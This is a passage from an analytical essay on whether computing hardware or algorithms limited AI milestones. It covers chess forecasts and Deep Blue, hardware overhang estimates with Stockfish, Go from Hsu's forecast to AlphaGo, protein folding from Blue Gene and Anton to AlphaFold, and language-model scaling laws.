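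The forecasts of the 1980s and 1990s were based on measurements. Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, calculated in the early 1980s that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies would compete for the world title. He later described the calculation as rough, and he gave no date.

Hsu started from the same measurements. As a student at Carnegie Mellon, he helped build Deep Thought, which examined 750,000 positions per second and was rated about 2,550. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) writes that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. In 1990, the Deep Thought team expected a successor to examine about a billion positions per second and play its first game in 1992. They thought the extra speed alone might make it stronger than Garry Kasparov, the world champion. In February 1990, the magazine Compute!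 (1990) reported that Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery had predicted a computer would be champion within four years.

| Forecast | Basis | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Progress in research | By 1967 | 30 years late |
| Ken Thompson, early 1980s | Rating gained per ply | At 12 or 13 plies | Deep Blue typically searched 12 |
| Deep Thought team, 1990 | A billion positions per second | From 1992 | 5 years late, at about a fifth of the speed |
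| Adams, 1990 | Not given | By 1994 | 3 years late |

The hardware-based forecasts were clearly better, but they also covered a much shorter period. By 1990 machines were already beating grandmasters. Thompson's forecast is the most impressive, since he made it when Belle searched about eight plies.

Hans Berliner, who led the rival chess machine project Hitech at Carnegie Mellon, did not accept that speed was what mattered. In a newsgroup exchange (Berliner and Hsu, 1990), he pointed out that Hitech's rating had risen from 2150 to 2413 in five years on the same hardware. By the Deep Blue team's rule, that 263-point gain would have required a machine about 20 times faster.

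### Deep Blue

Deep Blue was an IBM supercomputer with 30 nodes, each controlling 16 chess chips. The general-purpose processors searched the first few plies and handed the resulting positions to the chips, which searched the rest. A chip could examine up to 2.5 million positions per second. Together the chips could in theory examine more than a billion, but they were idle much of the time for lack of work, and Hsu gives the sustained speed as 200 million. The machine searched about 12 plies along every line and 40 or more along lines that looked critical.

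Moravec estimated that Deep Blue was equivalent to 3 million MIPS, and used this figure to support a forecast about the brain. He multiplied the 200 million positions it searched per second by the 16,000 instructions that an ordinary program needed for each. He also wrote that Deep Blue had 256 chips, but Hsu, who designed them, gives 480. Moravec was writing within months of the match and probably used IBM's publicity, where the number was also 256. The mistake doesn't affect his estimate because he didn't use the chip count to calculate it.

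Each chip also contained the evaluation function, which could recognise about 8,000 features of a position. The team set the value of each feature with help from grandmasters. Hsu thought the function judged a single position about as well as a middling amateur. For the opening, Deep Blue had a book of about 4,000 positions prepared by grandmasters, and it used statistics from 700,000 recorded games when the book didn't cover a position.

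The team's rule of 200 rating points per tenfold speed-up turned out to be optimistic. Deep Thought was about 300 points short of Kasparov, so by that rule a machine 32 times faster, examining 24 million positions per second, should have been his equal. Adjusting for American ratings, which ran higher than international ones, raises that speed to perhaps 50 million. The first version of Deep Blue searched up to 100 million positions per second and lost to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996.

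Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. Between the two matches, the team had roughly doubled Deep Blue's speed, worth 60 rating points by the rule, and substantially improved its evaluation function. Six games are too few to show how much each change contributed. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* notes that they are also too few to show that Deep Blue was the better player. The best program on the Swedish computer chess association's list did not pass the best human's rating until 2006, but the programs on that list ran on ordinary PCs.

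Most of the delay from 1992 to 1997 came from building the hardware. The chip in Deep Thought had taken about six months to design, while the one in Deep Blue took more than three years.

### Modern software on old PCs

A better method than Deep Blue's might not have needed a supercomputer. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020), the same LessWrong user estimated that Stockfish 8 needed only 68 MIPS to reach Kasparov's level. A PC with a 100 MHz Intel 486 processor, on sale in 1994, was that fast. By Moravec's conversion, Deep Blue had over 40,000 times as much computing power as that PC.

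Hippke ran Stockfish on a modern computer rather than a real 486. He limited how many positions it examined per move and worked out which old machine would have examined that many. In 2021 he matched the positions to old machines more directly and revised the date to 1997. PC programs of the time reached Kasparov's level in about 2006, so he concluded that chess had an overhang of about ten years.

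Hippke's own benchmarks suggest that the revised date is too late. His ratings imply that Stockfish needs to examine about 83,000 positions per move to play at Kasparov's level. A 75 MHz Pentium of 1995 examined 6,200 per second, so it would have needed 13 seconds. A 33 MHz Intel 386 of 1989 examined 1,000 per second and would have needed 83 seconds, less than half of the three minutes per move that players had in 1997. On these figures, a desktop PC running Stockfish could have played at the champion's level eight years before Deep Blue did.

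The same figures suggest that the hardware of 1967 might have been fast enough to fulfil Simon and Newell's forecast. The fastest computers of that year were perhaps a third as fast as that 386. With three minutes per move, Stockfish would be rated around 2,750 on them, roughly the level of the best players of the time. This estimate should be treated with caution, because those machines had less than a megabyte of memory, whereas Stockfish had up to a gigabyte in Hippke's tests. Hippke also warns that his dates for old hardware could be wrong by a factor of a few in speed, and his ratings come from games between programs, so they may not match the human scale.

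Real matches provide firmer evidence that Deep Blue used far more hardware than necessary. In 2003 the program Deep Junior drew a six-game match with Kasparov on a computer running at about 15 BIPS, around 1/200 of Moravec's figure for Deep Blue. Vladimir Kramnik, Kasparov's successor as champion, analyzed the 1997 games with the program Fritz on a laptop and was shocked to find that Fritz played better than Deep Blue.

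### Did programmers need modern machines to write it?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that programmers write software for the computers they have, so some of the software progress in measurements like Hippke's is really adaptation to bigger machines. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano 2021) proposed comparing old and new programs at both old and new hardware levels. For example, a new program might need only 1% of the old hardware to beat an old program, while the old program might need 10,000 times the new hardware to beat the new one. Software would then have improved 100-fold for small computers and 10,000-fold for large ones.

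Hippke's experiment was the first half of this test, and for that half the objection strengthens the result. Nobody has optimised Stockfish for a 386, so a program written for one could probably play even better.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) first compared Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, with a recent Stockfish on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so Hippke couldn't measure the gap. He then compared two versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021. The older one needed 32 times as much computing to match the newer one, while good desktop processors had become about eight times faster. He attributed 50 to 70% of the improvement to algorithms and the rest to hardware. The range is wide because Stockfish's developers measured a gap of 631 points in matches between versions of Stockfish, while a rating list with many programs put it at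 379.

But much of Stockfish's development depended on modern computers. Its developers test each proposed change by playing thousands of fast games and keep it only if the new version scores better. Nobody could have done that on the PCs of 1989. So a 386 may have been fast enough to run a champion, but even a laboratory full of them would have been poorly suited to developing one. Moravec made this argument in 1976, and chess supports it about as well as AlexNet does.

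A PC of the 1990s could have run the neural-network chess program Leela Chess Zero, but training it on one would not have been feasible. Hippke estimated that Leela could reach a rating of about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium. Stockfish 8 needed half as much computation for the same rating.

### Hsu's forecast for Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board with 361 points and try to surround territory. A typical position offers about 200 moves. The number of stones each player has on the board is a poor guide to who is ahead, because some stones can't be saved from capture, and a program may need a separate search to find out which.

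Most experts thought these problems ruled out Deep Blue's approach. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go. In 2007 the best programs still lost to good amateurs, but Hsu, by then at Microsoft, predicted in IEEE Spectrum that brute-force search could produce a machine of world-champion standard within ten years.

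He first dealt with the number of moves, using null-move pruning, which Deep Blue had not used. The program supposes that the player to move passes, then runs a shallow search. If the position is still very good for that player, the program stops searching there. Combined with alpha-beta pruning, this cuts the growth of the tree to about the fourth root of the number of moves. In Go, a 12-ply search would then lead to 200³, or 8 million, end positions.

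Hsu's method for scoring those positions relied on fights in Go being local. A program could work out once whether a group of stones would survive, store the answer, and reuse it until someone played nearby. With luck, scoring a position would then require examining between 1,000 and 1 million more.

At the upper end, this makes 8 trillion positions per move, which would have taken Deep Blue 11 hours to search. Hsu reckoned that a single new chip could be 100 times as fast as Deep Blue, that combining 480 of them would give another factor of 100, and that ten years of progress in chips would give a third factor of 100. Together, these would make a machine a million times faster than Deep Blue, able to search well over 100 trillion positions per second. His gut feeling was that a trillion per second would be enough. At that speed, searching 8 trillion positions would take eight seconds.

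The arithmetic is consistent, but it depends heavily on the cost of scoring. Hsu admitted that a board often has more than ten fights, and that if each affected the others, the cost could rise from a million positions to a million to the tenth power. No machine could have searched that many. Nobody built the machine, so it is still unknown whether storing results would have avoided this increase.

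### Random games and neural networks

In 2006, Go programmers found another way to score positions, called Monte Carlo tree search. It plays a position out to the end many times with random or nearly random moves and uses the share of wins as the score. It needs no evaluation function because counting the territory at the end of a game shows who won.

The program builds its tree gradually. For each random game, called a playout, it goes down the tree from the current position, adds a new position at the bottom, plays to the end, and updates the record of every move it passed through. On the way down it chooses the move with the highest value of

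w/n + c × √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of playouts that used the move, w is how many of them it won, N is the total for the position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second favours moves that the program has hardly tried.

Suppose that after 100 playouts, move A has won 36 of 60, move B 15 of 30 and move C 4 of 10. With c = 1, their values are 0.88, 0.89 and 1.08, so the program tries C next even though it has the lowest win rate. If C keeps losing, its value soon falls below the others, and most later playouts go to A and B.

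Using random play as a guide worked very well on small boards. IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* describes a game on a 9-by-9 board in August 2009 in which the program Fuego had a Go master, Chou, in serious trouble although it knew only the rules. On the full board, the best programs could beat professionals only with a head start of several stones. Random play is too crude a guide to fights that only a precise sequence of moves can win.

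AlphaGo, from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, kept the tree search and added two convolutional networks, the kind of network that had won the ImageNet contest. The policy network assigned a probability to each move. It learned from about 30 million positions in 160,000 games between strong players on the internet, and its first choice matched the human move 57% of the time. It then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. The value network estimated the chance of winning from a position. It learned from another 30 million positions, each from a different game AlphaGo played against itself.

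AlphaGo's search first tried the moves that the policy network rated highest, and scored each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a fast playout. This avoided both of Hsu's problems, because the policy network narrowed the 200 moves to a few worth examining and the value network evaluated a position without working through every fight.

DeepMind trained the networks on 50 GPUs in about a month. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, using 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1, using 48 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. According to Google Research's *AlphaGo*, experts had expected this to take at least another ten years.

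The hardware in the Fan Hui match probably mattered less than its size suggests. The full system won 77% of its games against a version with eight GPUs. Using 22 times as many GPUs therefore added 210 Elo points, or about 160 for each tenfold increase, so the smaller version would still have been very strong.

### Less computing to play, more to learn

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned without any human games. After three days of training, it won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee Sedol, using four TPUs to the earlier version's 48.

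In those three days of training, however, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. At roughly 200 moves per game and 1,600 network evaluations per move, that is 1.6 trillion evaluations of about 17 billion FLOP each, or 2.7 × 10²² FLOP. This is more than 50,000 times as much computation as AlexNet's training used, and probably over 100 times as much as the original AlphaGo's.

Better training methods soon reduced the computing needed for training. In 2019 David Wu's program KataGo overtook the best open copy of DeepMind's approach after training for 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, using about a fiftieth of the computing that comparable programs had used. KataGo can also play well with little computing. A commenter on Christiano's post reported that it ranked as a strong amateur on a public Go server while running on a single processor core and evaluating one position per move.

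Go therefore had a large hardware overhang for inference. A longer run of AlphaGo Zero produced a bigger network that was rated 3,055 without search, close to the 3,144 of the version that beat Fan Hui. One evaluation of this network takes about 34 billion FLOP. The desktop computer of 2000 that would have needed 12 years to train AlexNet could have done one in about half a minute, so it could have played at close to a professional level if given the trained weights. Training even KataGo on that computer would have taken more than 5,000 years. The fastest supercomputer of 2000 might have needed several years, and the fastest of 2005 a few months.

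### The right date for the wrong reason

Hsu expected people to lose their lead at Go by 2017, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. His timing was excellent, and much better than Go programmers' forecasts, but his forecast was a bad guide to what to work on in 2007 because he recommended custom search chips over learning. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions per second than Deep Blue had, and so at least ten million times fewer than Hsu thought necessary.

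His hardware figure also comes close to one estimate for AlphaGo, but mostly by luck. A trillion positions per second is 5,000 times Deep Blue's speed, and Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo had about 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power. They counted every modern chip as 16 processors, although one TPU contains about 65,000 multipliers, and their list of AlphaGo's hardware appears to combine different versions of the system.

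Hsu's date was probably not pure luck. He expected chips to keep improving quickly, and the same improvement made DeepMind's GPUs possible. He was also right that search matters. Looking ahead raised AlphaGo Zero's rating from about 3,000 to above 5,100. But he wrongly thought that a program would have to get its judgement from search as well.

It is reasonable to treat Hsu's forecast as an upper limit on the date, because he claimed that one particular method would work by 2017, and another method could succeed sooner. By that standard, the forecast was right about the date. But nobody has tested his method, so the forecast is almost no evidence that one can predict a capability by calculating the hardware it needs. The chess forecasts of the 1980s and 1990s are better evidence for that, even though their dates were less accurate, because the machine that won used the method the forecasters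 had measured.

In chess, hardware was the main limit on brute-force search from the late 1970s until 1997. Better algorithms could have replaced most of that hardware, perhaps from 1989 onwards, but programmers needed faster machines to find them. The lag between sufficient hardware and the capability was about zero, since IBM built the hardware for the purpose. In Go, algorithms were the main limit until 2015, and training hardware was also a limit until at least the mid-2000s. The lag for Hsu's forecast is negative because the capability arrived before any machine could search a trillion positions per second. Data was a minor limit in both games. Deep Blue used recorded games only for openings, and AlphaGo Zero used none. Validation was not a limit in either game.

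## Protein structure: supercomputers and AlphaFold

On 6 December 1999, two and a half years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, IBM announced a $100 million project to build a computer called Blue Gene. It was meant to perform more than a quadrillion operations per second (one petaflop), 500 times as many as the fastest computers of the day. Its first task would be to "model the folding of human proteins", according to the press release reproduced in *Blue Matter* (Germain, 2005).

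A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does in the body, and misfolding plays a part in diseases such as Alzheimer's. Biologists could find the sequence of amino acids fairly easily, but measuring a single shape could take months or years. A computer could not try every shape either, because a chain of 100 amino acids has something like 10¹⁰⁰ possible shapes.

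Some people expected Blue Gene to calculate a protein's shape from its sequence. A lecture slide from the period, *Protein structure prediction*, describes it as designed for that purpose and "just powerful enough for the task if no unexpected complications arise". The biochemist Samuel Landry was more cautious in Salon's *Blue Gene* (1999), saying that massive computing power had already produced structures that occasionally resembled the real thing, but that structures good enough for designing drugs were a long way off.

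### Simulating a protein step by step

IBM's team used molecular dynamics, which follows every atom in the protein and the water around it. At each step, the program calculates the force F on each atom from the positions of the others. It then updates the atom's velocity v and position x over a short time Δt. For an atom of mass m, the simplest version is

new v = v + (F/m) × Δt

new x = x + (new v) × Δt.

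The new positions change the forces, so the program has to calculate them all again before the next step.

The fastest motions in a protein simulation are the vibrations of chemically bonded atoms, which limit each step to around a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), as Suits, Pitman and colleagues (2005) explain in *Overview of molecular dynamics techniques and early scientific results*. With much longer steps, two bonded atoms could fly past each other before the program recalculated the force between them. Simulating a microsecond therefore takes about a billion steps, and many proteins need milliseconds or longer to fold.

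Techglimpse's *IBM’s Blue Gene exploring Protein Folding mystery* gives a crude estimate of the work for a petaflop machine. Simulating 100 microseconds takes 10¹¹ steps. A protein and its water might have 32,000 atoms, with about 10⁹ interactions between them, and each interaction takes about 1,000 instructions:

10¹¹ × 10⁹ × 1,000 = 10²³ instructions.

At 10¹⁵ instructions per second, this takes 10⁸ seconds, or just over three years, for a tenth of a millisecond of one protein.

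Better methods reduced the requirement. The estimate assumes that the program compares every atom with every other, but IBM's software compared only atoms close together and calculated the long-range electrical forces on a grid. *Progress in Scaling Biomolecular Simulations to Petaflop Scale Platforms*, by Fitch, Rayshubskiy and colleagues, describes a simulation of 43,222 atoms in which this reduced the number of pairs compared per step from more than 900 million to about 9 million.

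### What Blue Gene and Anton achieved

The first machine in the family, Blue Gene/L, was running simulations by 2005. The largest had a peak speed of 360 trillion operations per second, about a third of the original goal. IBM's researchers used a smaller one to simulate rhodopsin, a light-sensing protein in the eye, for up to about two microseconds. They also studied how lysozyme, another protein, misfolds.

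Adding processors soon brought little speedup. In Germain's measurements, quadrupling the nodes from 4,096 to 16,384, each with two processors, only reduced the time per step from 3.9 to 3.1 milliseconds. The processors have to exchange data at every step and can't start the next one until the exchange is finished. A petaflop machine with more of the same processors would therefore have completed a single simulation hardly any sooner. As with Tesla's Hardware 3, operations per second were a poor guide to what the machine could do.

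One way around this is to run many short simulations at once. In an early study, IBM's team ran 237 of them on a fragment of 16 amino acids, then combined the results statistically to estimate how the fragment folds.

D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, instead reduced the time per step by building Anton, a computer just for molecular dynamics. Shaw, Dror and colleagues (2009) report in *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton* that Anton's 512 chips had fixed circuits for calculating the forces between nearby atoms. Messages between chips took tens of nanoseconds, compared with microseconds in an ordinary cluster. The team also adapted the algorithm to the chips, calculating more of the forces pair by pair and using a coarser grid for the rest. These changes nearly halved the program's speed on an ordinary processor but more than doubled it on Anton.

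| | Simulated per day | Time needed for 100 microseconds | Longest published simulation by 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petaflop machine, by the crude estimate | 0.09 microseconds | 3 years | None |
| Blue Gene/L, 16,384 nodes | 0.055 microseconds | 5 years | 2 microseconds |
| Anton, 512 chips | 15 microseconds | 1 week | 1,031 microseconds |

(The simulated proteins differed in size, so the comparison is rough.)

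Anton began running in October 2008. Two years later, *Atomic level characterization of the structural dynamics of proteins* (Shaw et al., 2010) described a small piece of protein that folded and unfolded several times in simulation, always by the same route. Faster hardware had made it possible to watch folding, at least for small proteins. But in 2009 nobody knew how accurate the standard force formulas would be over such long simulations.

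### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested predictions of proteins' final shapes. Every two years, entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose shapes are not yet public, and the organisers compare the predictions with laboratory measurements. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, accuracy improved slowly until 2016, with almost no progress on the hardest proteins, then rose sharply in 2018 and 2020.

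The older methods had access to big computers too. Mueller (2006), in *SDSC Helps Speed High-Tech Drug Design*, reports that researchers ran the prediction program Rosetta on a Blue Gene with 40,000 processors. In under three hours they finished a prediction that had previously taken weeks.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won in 2020 with a median error of 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) for the protein's backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entry had a median error of 2.8 ångströms (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*).

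AlphaFold 2 is a neural network and doesn't simulate folding. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein shapes that biologists have measured over decades. The archive covers about 100,000 different proteins. For each protein, AlphaFold 2 also uses related sequences from other organisms, though most of these sequences have no measured shape. One of its databases holds 2.2 billion sequences.

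Related sequences contain indirect evidence of a protein's shape. Suppose amino acids 20 and 75 touch in the folded protein. If a mutation replaces number 20 with a larger amino acid, the protein may work only if number 75 is replaced with a smaller one. Across thousands of related proteins, the two tend to change together, which suggests they are neighbours even though they are far apart in the chain.

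The network works with two tables. One contains the related sequences, with a column for each position in the chain, and the other has an entry for every pair of positions. Both tables pass through 48 blocks of layers, which use each table to update the other. The blocks also compare positions in groups of three, because the distances between them have to be consistent. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C cannot be 20 apart. Another group of layers then places the amino acids in space, starting with all of them at a single point. The whole process runs several times, refining the result each time.

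DeepMind trained AlphaFold on 128 cores of its TPU chips for about 11 days. To get more training examples, the team used an earlier version to predict shapes for about 350,000 protein sequences, then trained the final version on the most confident predictions along with measured shapes. Waymo later used a similar method to label its driving recordings.

### Training compared with simulation

At Google's published speed for the chips, 128 cores could perform at most 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 11 days, about a quarter of what AlphaGo Zero needed for its first three days of training. (Thompson and colleagues appear to put the 11-day total at 1.2 × 10²².) In the time Blue Gene/L would have needed to simulate one protein for 100 microseconds, it could have performed about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP.

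Training AlphaFold 2 took about as much computing as simulating a single protein for 50 microseconds. This comparison somewhat understates the computing DeepMind used, because it trained five final networks and must have run many experiments before them. Once trained, AlphaFold 2 can predict the shape of a protein with 384 amino acids in about a minute on one graphics processor, plus the time to search for related sequences.

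By the same arithmetic, the largest Blue Gene/L could have trained one such network in about eight months. Sequoia, a 2012 Blue Gene, could have done it in four or five days. These are best-case estimates, since the network might have run inefficiently on either machine, but they suggest a hardware overhang existed by 2012 at the latest.

The data and the algorithm were further from ready. In 2005, the Protein Data Bank had about a quarter as many entries as in 2018, and the sequence databases were several hundred times smaller. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences. Removing two large databases, which include sequences from soil and seawater, lowered the average score by 6 points out of 100. The 2005 data might still have been enough for a weaker version of AlphaFold, but the network relies on the methods behind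 transformers, which researchers developed only in the 2010s.

### How proteins fold, and what they fold into

One could reasonably object that Blue Gene and AlphaFold answered different questions. AlphaFold addresses only the last of the three Germain lists: why a protein folds, how it folds so quickly, and what structure it folds into.

IBM's promise was mainly about the process of folding. In its 1999 announcement, IBM spoke of learning "more about how proteins fold", and Suits and colleagues still gave the mechanisms of folding as the goal in 2005. So AlphaFold did not achieve what Blue Gene had failed to achieve, though Anton came much closer.

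But many of the people who welcomed Blue Gene wanted to know a protein's final shape. In IT World Canada's *Blue Gene to bridge petaflop performance*, a biologist said that a computer able to predict a protein's structure from its sequence would be "an extremely powerful tool". Predicting structure turned out not to require simulating the folding. Some proteins take a second or more to fold, and Anton, at 15 simulated microseconds a day, would need over 180 years to simulate one second. A forecast that assumed structure prediction had to wait for simulation would have given a date far too late.

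Newer networks can also predict some of a protein's motion. Microsoft's BioEmu, published in 2025, generates thousands of the shapes that a protein moves between, in roughly the right proportions, within an hour on one graphics processor. It does not show how long each change takes or what happens along the way, so those questions still need simulation. Microsoft trained it partly on more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics simulation. Simulations can therefore provide training data for a network that needs far less computing.

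### Can a correlation show that hardware was the limit?

Protein structure is one of the five fields in which Thompson and colleagues measured how much of the improvement is explained by computing power. For each field, they fitted a straight line relating the performance of systems over the years to the logarithm of the computing power behind them. The slope is the performance gain from a tenfold increase in computing power, and the variation explained measures how closely the results follow the line.

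Performance and computing power both rose over time in most of these fields, and any two quantities that do so will look closely related. Thompson and colleagues therefore also tested whether performance improved most when computing power grew most. The last column gives the result:

| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained | Variation explained, using changes only |
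|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% | 24% |
| Temperature, 3 days ahead | 22 | Error 0.33°F smaller | 94% | 37% |
| Temperature, 7 days ahead | 18 | Error 0.30°F smaller | 73% | 3% |
| Protein structure | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 95% |
| Offshore oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 18% |

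The test on changes may understate the effect of faster computers, because programmers may need years to make full use of them. Even so, the drop in most fields suggests that the shared upward trend accounts for much of the high percentages.

Oil exploration has a related problem. In the fitted model, BP's success rate rose by 43 percentage points with each tenfold increase in computing power and fell by 14 points a year as the easy oil ran out. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. Taken literally, the model implies that computing raised the success rate by about 230 points and depletion lowered it by about 290, although the rate can only range from 0 to 100%. The two trends are so similar that the data can't separate them reliably.

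The 95% figure that makes protein structure look like an exception rests on four changes among five systems. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers from the contest and could work out the computing power for only five. Two of these were versions of AlphaFold, which differed from the others in method as well as in computing power.

They also report an experiment that fits the definition of a binding constraint much better, in which Rosetta's developers used more computing power with the same method. The text describes gains of 3 to 8% for each tenfold increase, but the published estimates imply only 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100, about a tenth of the 6.7 points found by comparing different systems. On the hardest proteins, Rosetta scored in the low 30s while AlphaFold 2 scored about 92 in the contest, so no realistic amount of extra computing would have closed the gap.

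Computing power still explained 77 to 97% of the variation in Rosetta's results, because nothing else changed. It can therefore explain a high percentage of the variation even when its effect is very small.

As evidence of cause and effect beyond the correlations, Thompson and colleagues point out that the US weather agency can let a forecast run for twice as long as its deadline allows and see whether it improves. This is good evidence that hardware limits weather forecasts, because the software and the observations stay the same. The limit also makes physical sense, since halving the grid spacing in three dimensions takes eight times as much computing. They add that organisations would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that did not help. That argument is weaker, because an organisation can be wrong about what it needs, or buy a computer for several reasons, as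 IBM did with Blue Gene.

Hardware was the main limit on simulating how proteins fold until 2008, though the shortage was in the speed of successive steps rather than in total operations. Algorithms and data were the main limits on predicting proteins' final shape until about 2018, and hardware was a smaller one. Validation did not limit structure prediction, because the contest could score each method against measured shapes within months. The first petaflop computer appeared in 2008, and researchers simulated the folding of a small protein about two years later and predicted structures accurately 12 years later. The longer lag is evidence against the expectation that Blue Gene would predict structures, but not against IBM's own promise.

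## Language models: progress by adding compute

IBM announced Blue Gene without having measured how much a faster computer would improve its results. In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI published such a measurement for language models. AI companies have since spent enormous sums on computers, partly because of it.

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. Researchers measure its loss as Waymo did for its driving networks, using the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

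### Two scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When they chose the best model size for each budget and had plenty of text, the loss followed

loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.05,

where C is training compute in petaflop-days, each about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Ten times the compute reduces the loss by 11%, and halving it takes about a million times as much. The shape of the network hardly mattered. One with 6 wide layers came within 3% of one with 48 narrow layers.

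Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the formulas would eventually contradict one another, at about 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten. They thought that point was still "many orders of magnitude away", but within two years DeepMind used two-thirds of that compute to train its model Gopher.

Their advice on how to spend a larger budget was a more practical problem. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers built very large models, such as Gopher with 280 billion weights, and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

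Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and reached a different answer. They fitted the formula

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. They found that N and D should grow equally, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each.

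Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Developers lower it gradually during a run. Kaplan's team used one schedule for all its runs and measured losses partway through, before the rate had fallen. This made training on less text look worse than it was. Most of the team's models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's.

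To see what the correction means, take Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so C = 6ND. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb from Hoffmann's work, which is 20 tokens per weight. Substituting D = 20N gives

120N² = 5.76 × 10²³,

so N is about 69 billion and D is about 1.4 trillion. The DeepMind team trained almost exactly this model and called it Chinchilla.

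The formula also helps to explain what was wrong with Gopher. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), the 20-to-1 rule corresponds to values of about 0.35 for both α and β, with B about 2.85 times A. This table uses those values and sets Gopher's loss above the floor E at 100:

| | Weights | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total above the floor |
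|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 26 | 74 | 100 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 43 | 43 | 86 |

An infinitely large Gopher would have removed only about a quarter of the avoidable loss. DeepMind was limited by its knowledge of how to use the compute, not by a lack of text. It trained both Gopher and Chinchilla on the same collection, and even Chinchilla did not get through all of it.

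The best ratio of training tokens to weights varies. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that it is lower for higher-quality text, and Waymo found that much smaller models trained on more data work best for driving. Many developers also deliberately train on well over 20 tokens per weight, because a smaller model costs less to run.

### What the formulas left out

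The scaling laws accurately predicted error on text, but not when a model would gain a particular ability. Kaplan's team warned that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements".

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and one wrong step spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 1% of such problems. At 90% it solves 12%, at 95% it solves 36%, and at 99% it solves 82%. The loss could improve steadily while the skill seemed to appear suddenly. Forecasting when the skill will appear requires knowing how many steps the problem takes and how the loss relates to success at each one, and scaling laws provide neither.

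Exam scores illustrate the difficulty. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% and Gopher scored 60.0%. Gopher had used less than twice as much training compute, which by Kaplan's formula should reduce the loss by about 3%. (The two companies used different text, which probably explains some of the gap.)

Chinchilla then scored 67.6% in March 2022. A group of 73 experienced forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023. But Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of the subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, so a lower loss did not guarantee improvement in every skill.

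### Could a supercomputer of 2005 have trained GPT-2?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion weights and could write several coherent paragraphs, which no earlier program did reliably. OpenAI did not publish GPT-2's training compute, but Kaplan's team trained models of the same size. Their standard run took 250,000 steps of 524,288 tokens, or about 131 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, a run of that length at GPT-2's size used 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 2,500 times as much as AlexNet.

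These are the times that the fastest supercomputers of earlier years would have needed:

| Supercomputer | Peak speed, trillion FLOP per second | Time at 30% of peak | Time at 10% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI White, 2000 | 12 | 11 years | 32 years |
| Blue Gene/L, 2005 | 360 | 4 months | 13 months |
| Tianhe-1A, 2010 | 4,700 | 10 days | 1 month |

The last column may be more realistic, because exchanging data between processors would have slowed training, as it slowed Blue Gene/L's protein simulations. Even so, the hardware for one training run clearly existed by 2010, and arguably by 2005.

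Enough text existed too, though few people had it. In 2006 Google published statistics on word sequences from about a trillion words of public web pages, far more than GPT-2 needed, although OpenAI collected GPT-2's text by following links that users of Reddit, which only opened in 2005, had voted for. In 2007 Google researchers built language models from up to two trillion tokens. Those models were mostly counts of how often short sequences of words occurred. They helped with translation but could not produce a paragraph that kept to one subject.

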